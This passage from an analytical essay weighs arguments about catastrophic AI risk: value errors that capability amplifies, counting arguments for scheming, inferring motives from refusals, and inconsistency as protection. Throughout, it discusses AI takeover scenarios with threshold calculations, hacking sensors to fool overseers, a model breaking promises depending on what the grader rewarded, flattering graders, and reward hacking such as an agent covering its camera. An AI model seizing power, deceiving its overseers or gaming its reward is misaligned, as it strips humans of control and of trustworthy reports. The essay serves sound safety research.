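The other is "rapid swamping", in which the AI values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the AI's aversion to disempowering humanity. Suppose the AI subtracts 10 billion points for disempowering humanity and adds 1 point for every paperclip. It leaves people in charge if seizing power would let it make only a billion extra paperclips, but takes over once it is capable enough to make 100 billion extra, even though its values haven't changed. Swamping is therefore a natural way to repair the argument when an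 AI has open-ended goals, unless it also has a constraint that no number of paperclips can outweigh.

Grace doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous, and she finds it hard to describe a slight difference in values that would be. People's values also differ from one another, even after long reflection, so human values are more like a region than a single point. AI systems already learn what human faces look like well enough that the faces they generate almost never lack a nose. If an AI learned our values equally well, she suggests, the result might be fine.

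Jenner and Treutlein reply that a difference can be small in two ways. Let U(*s*) be the value that people place on an outcome *s*, and U′(*s*) the value the AI places on it. Suppose these never differ by more than ε. If the AI chooses the outcome *s*′ that it likes best, and people would have chosen *s*\*, then

U(*s*′) ≥ U′(*s*′) − ε ≥ U′(*s*\*) − ε ≥ U(*s*\*) − 2ε

On a scale from 0 to 100 with ε equal to 1, people lose at most 2 points. Grace is right that differences of this kind are harmless.

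The dangerous kind of error is tiny in nearly all situations and enormous in a few. Jenner and Treutlein's main example is an AI that hacks every sensor so that things look fine to people when they are not. Suppose the AI rates this outcome 100 and people would rate it 0, but they agree on the other 999,999 of a million outcomes. The average error is only 0.0001 points. A weak system might never find the misrated outcome, but a very capable one that searches for the highest score may well do so. Generating a typical face is a poor comparison for the same reason. If a program instead searches for the image that a face detector rates highest, the result doesn't look like a face.

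Ngo and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI has learned to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, its search for profitable strategies will probably find some that it considers honest but we would call dishonest.

This repair is strong because it explains how greater capability could turn a rare error into a frequent one. But the error must also be catastrophic, and a dishonest sales campaign is far less serious than disempowering humanity. Thorstad expects misgeneralization to become rarer and milder as systems encounter more varied environments. We need empirical evidence to learn how often highly trained systems make large, rare errors about human control, because we can't work it out from the formula or from reasoning about faces.

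### Most possible goals

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that misaligned AI would be dangerous even if the instrumental convergence thesis were false. Humans need very specific conditions to flourish, so "most possible goals" of an artificial general intelligence would be bad for us. They compare building one to learning that superintelligent aliens with unknown intentions and the power to enslave or destroy humanity are on their way.

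The comparison with aliens is a good argument for caution, but developers influence the goals of AIs, while nobody has influenced the aliens' goals. Most arrangements of letters are not words, yet almost everything in a printed book is a word, because somebody chose the arrangement. The argument needs a premise about which goals training tends to produce before it can get from the number of bad goals to the probability that an AI has one.

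Carlsmith thinks counting arguments underlie much of the case for expecting AIs to scheme, but he stresses that training can overcome a very large numerical advantage for goals that lead to scheming. If each of a hundred updates ruled out at least half of the remaining goals, at most about one in 10³⁰ of the original goals would be left, and a hundred updates might be a small part of an AI's training.

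However, training can rule out a goal only if the goal affects behaviour in training or training disfavours it for another reason, such as complexity. If two equally simple goals lead to the same behaviour in every training task, training can't rule out either, however many updates there are. Ngo and colleagues describe three ways in which an unwanted goal could keep earning high reward. Graders might consistently reward the wrong thing, such as being convincing instead of being right. The AI might learn to pursue the recorded score itself. Or a goal such as gathering resources might happen to help in many training tasks.

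These possibilities repair the argument properly, because they are about what training rewards. They also make it almost irrelevant how many possible goals are harmful. If graders consistently reward flattery, an AI might learn to flatter them even if most possible goals were harmless. Without an account of what training rewards, the step from most possible goals to the goals of trained systems is the most serious gap in the case for expecting catastrophe.

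### What a chatbot's refusal shows

Sceptics sometimes infer an AI's motives from its understanding of morality. Thorstad discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's scenario in which people ask a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person tumours, because this is the fastest way to test treatments. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. Its answer was no, because its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. He concludes that GPT-4o understood not to pursue the goal at all costs and responded to competing aims.

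The answer is good evidence of understanding. It also weakens Russell's scenario, which depends on an AI that takes an instruction absurdly literally. A system that interprets "as quickly as possible" roughly as a doctor would is unlikely to make that particular mistake.

The model's answer to Thorstad's question is much weaker evidence of what the system would do. The question described the harmful plan, whereas an agent doing real research would have to notice the harm for itself among thousands of other steps. The model also gave up nothing by refusing, since it had no experiment to finish. And a model that cared only about approval would have given the same answer.

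In the o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues, whether the model kept its promise late in training depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. It could hardly have understood promises in one case and not in the other, so the experiments show that a model can understand a promise and still break it. Ngo and colleagues explain why this is possible. A model may know exactly what its developers want, but the training process selects the model's goals, and it selects for doing well in training.

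Thorstad's inference can be repaired if training reliably connects moral understanding to action. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a harmful shortcut and a slower honest route, without drawing attention to the shortcut, and checking whether the agent still avoids the harm when it has no reason to suspect a test. A single conversation would leave a serious gap in the evidence. An AI could understand morality without caring about it, but that possibility doesn't show that it will turn out that way.

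### Are inconsistent AIs harmless?

In Grace's imagined future, the Walmart AI and its counterparts have no apparent desire to optimise the universe "because they aren't maximizing a general utility function". Her example is coherent, but her explanation doesn't hold for AIs in general, since an AI can fall far short of maximising utility and still take a dangerous opportunity when it sees one.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that departing from the ideal of a rational, coherent maximiser doesn't make a system insensitive to instrumental incentives. People have conflicting habits and impulses, yet many would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely. A training method that only reinforces successful actions doesn't prevent planning either, because a neural network can learn to plan internally.

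Their reply shows that inconsistent AIs could seek power, but an AI can respond to an incentive without following it to an extreme. Someone who drives across town for cheaper petrol won't necessarily steal it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that systems which aren't coherent maximisers, or which have closed-ended goals, may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking than people sometimes assume. They add that researchers still need to test this in complex environments.

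Inconsistency protects people less against short dangerous plans than against long ones. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance each day of dropping whatever it is doing. It would keep to a 30-day plan only about 21% of the time, but to a one-day plan 95% of the time. Inconsistency would therefore often interrupt a long, secret campaign but rarely a quick theft of passwords. It also protects people less as capability grows, because a more capable AI could carry out the same plan in fewer days. The sceptic can repair the argument only by showing that the AI's inconsistency would interrupt the dangerous plans available to it.

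### Modest goals in today's systems

Soares wrote his post in 2023 partly to answer people who said that "LLMs turned out to be not very want-y" and asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. He replied that language models showed little sign of wanting things because they were still bad at long tasks. A reviewer of the post made the same point by comparing someone worried about AI, who might be glad that models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals, with an investor, who might complain that no model can run a company. Both are describing the same fact, and developers are working to change it.

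Models can now complete much longer tasks and have become more persistent in some ways, but this hasn't shown that they care about anything beyond their assignments. Soares was right that the models of 2023 were a poor guide to the persistence of later ones, but that doesn't establish that outcome breadth will grow as well.

Even an AI with unchanging goals can behave modestly until it becomes more capable. The AI in the earlier example values its best benign alternative at 100, a failed takeover at 0 and a successful one at 1,000. If it has no inhibitions, it will attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 10%. A gain in capability that raises its estimate from 9% to 11% would therefore lead it to stop doing its job and attempt a takeover. Before that gain, an observer might reasonably have concluded that it was content.

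So the sceptic needs a premise that whatever keeps today's systems from seeking power will still do so when they are more capable. These systems may have limited goals or strong inhibitions, or they may simply lack a realistic opportunity, which is a reason that will not last. Tests in which a model believes it has a real chance to gain power could help distinguish these explanations. The premise is fairly safe when the argument moves from one model to a slightly more capable one, but relying on it leaves a serious gap when the conclusion is about superintelligence.

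### Failing and not caring

An AI can fail at a task because it lacks skill, so failure doesn't show that it cared little about succeeding. People who accept Soares's view that being bad at long tasks goes with having few desires may still make this inference, which reassures sceptics.

Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what will happen after each action and one that estimates how much reward each result will bring. Bad predictions make the agent fail at whatever it is trying to do, while systematically wrong reward estimates make it succeed at the wrong thing. Improving only the predictions would make such an agent less clumsy, but could also make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

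This slide is the easiest of the ten to correct, because researchers can test skill separately, as Everitt and colleagues did in their experiments with blocks. Researchers can also record both what an agent sets out to do and what it achieves, as in the *Just Do It!?* experiments.

Thorstad mentions an agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. A less capable agent with the same goal might never have discovered the bucket. It would have watered a few plants, missed others, and seemed harmless and weakly motivated.
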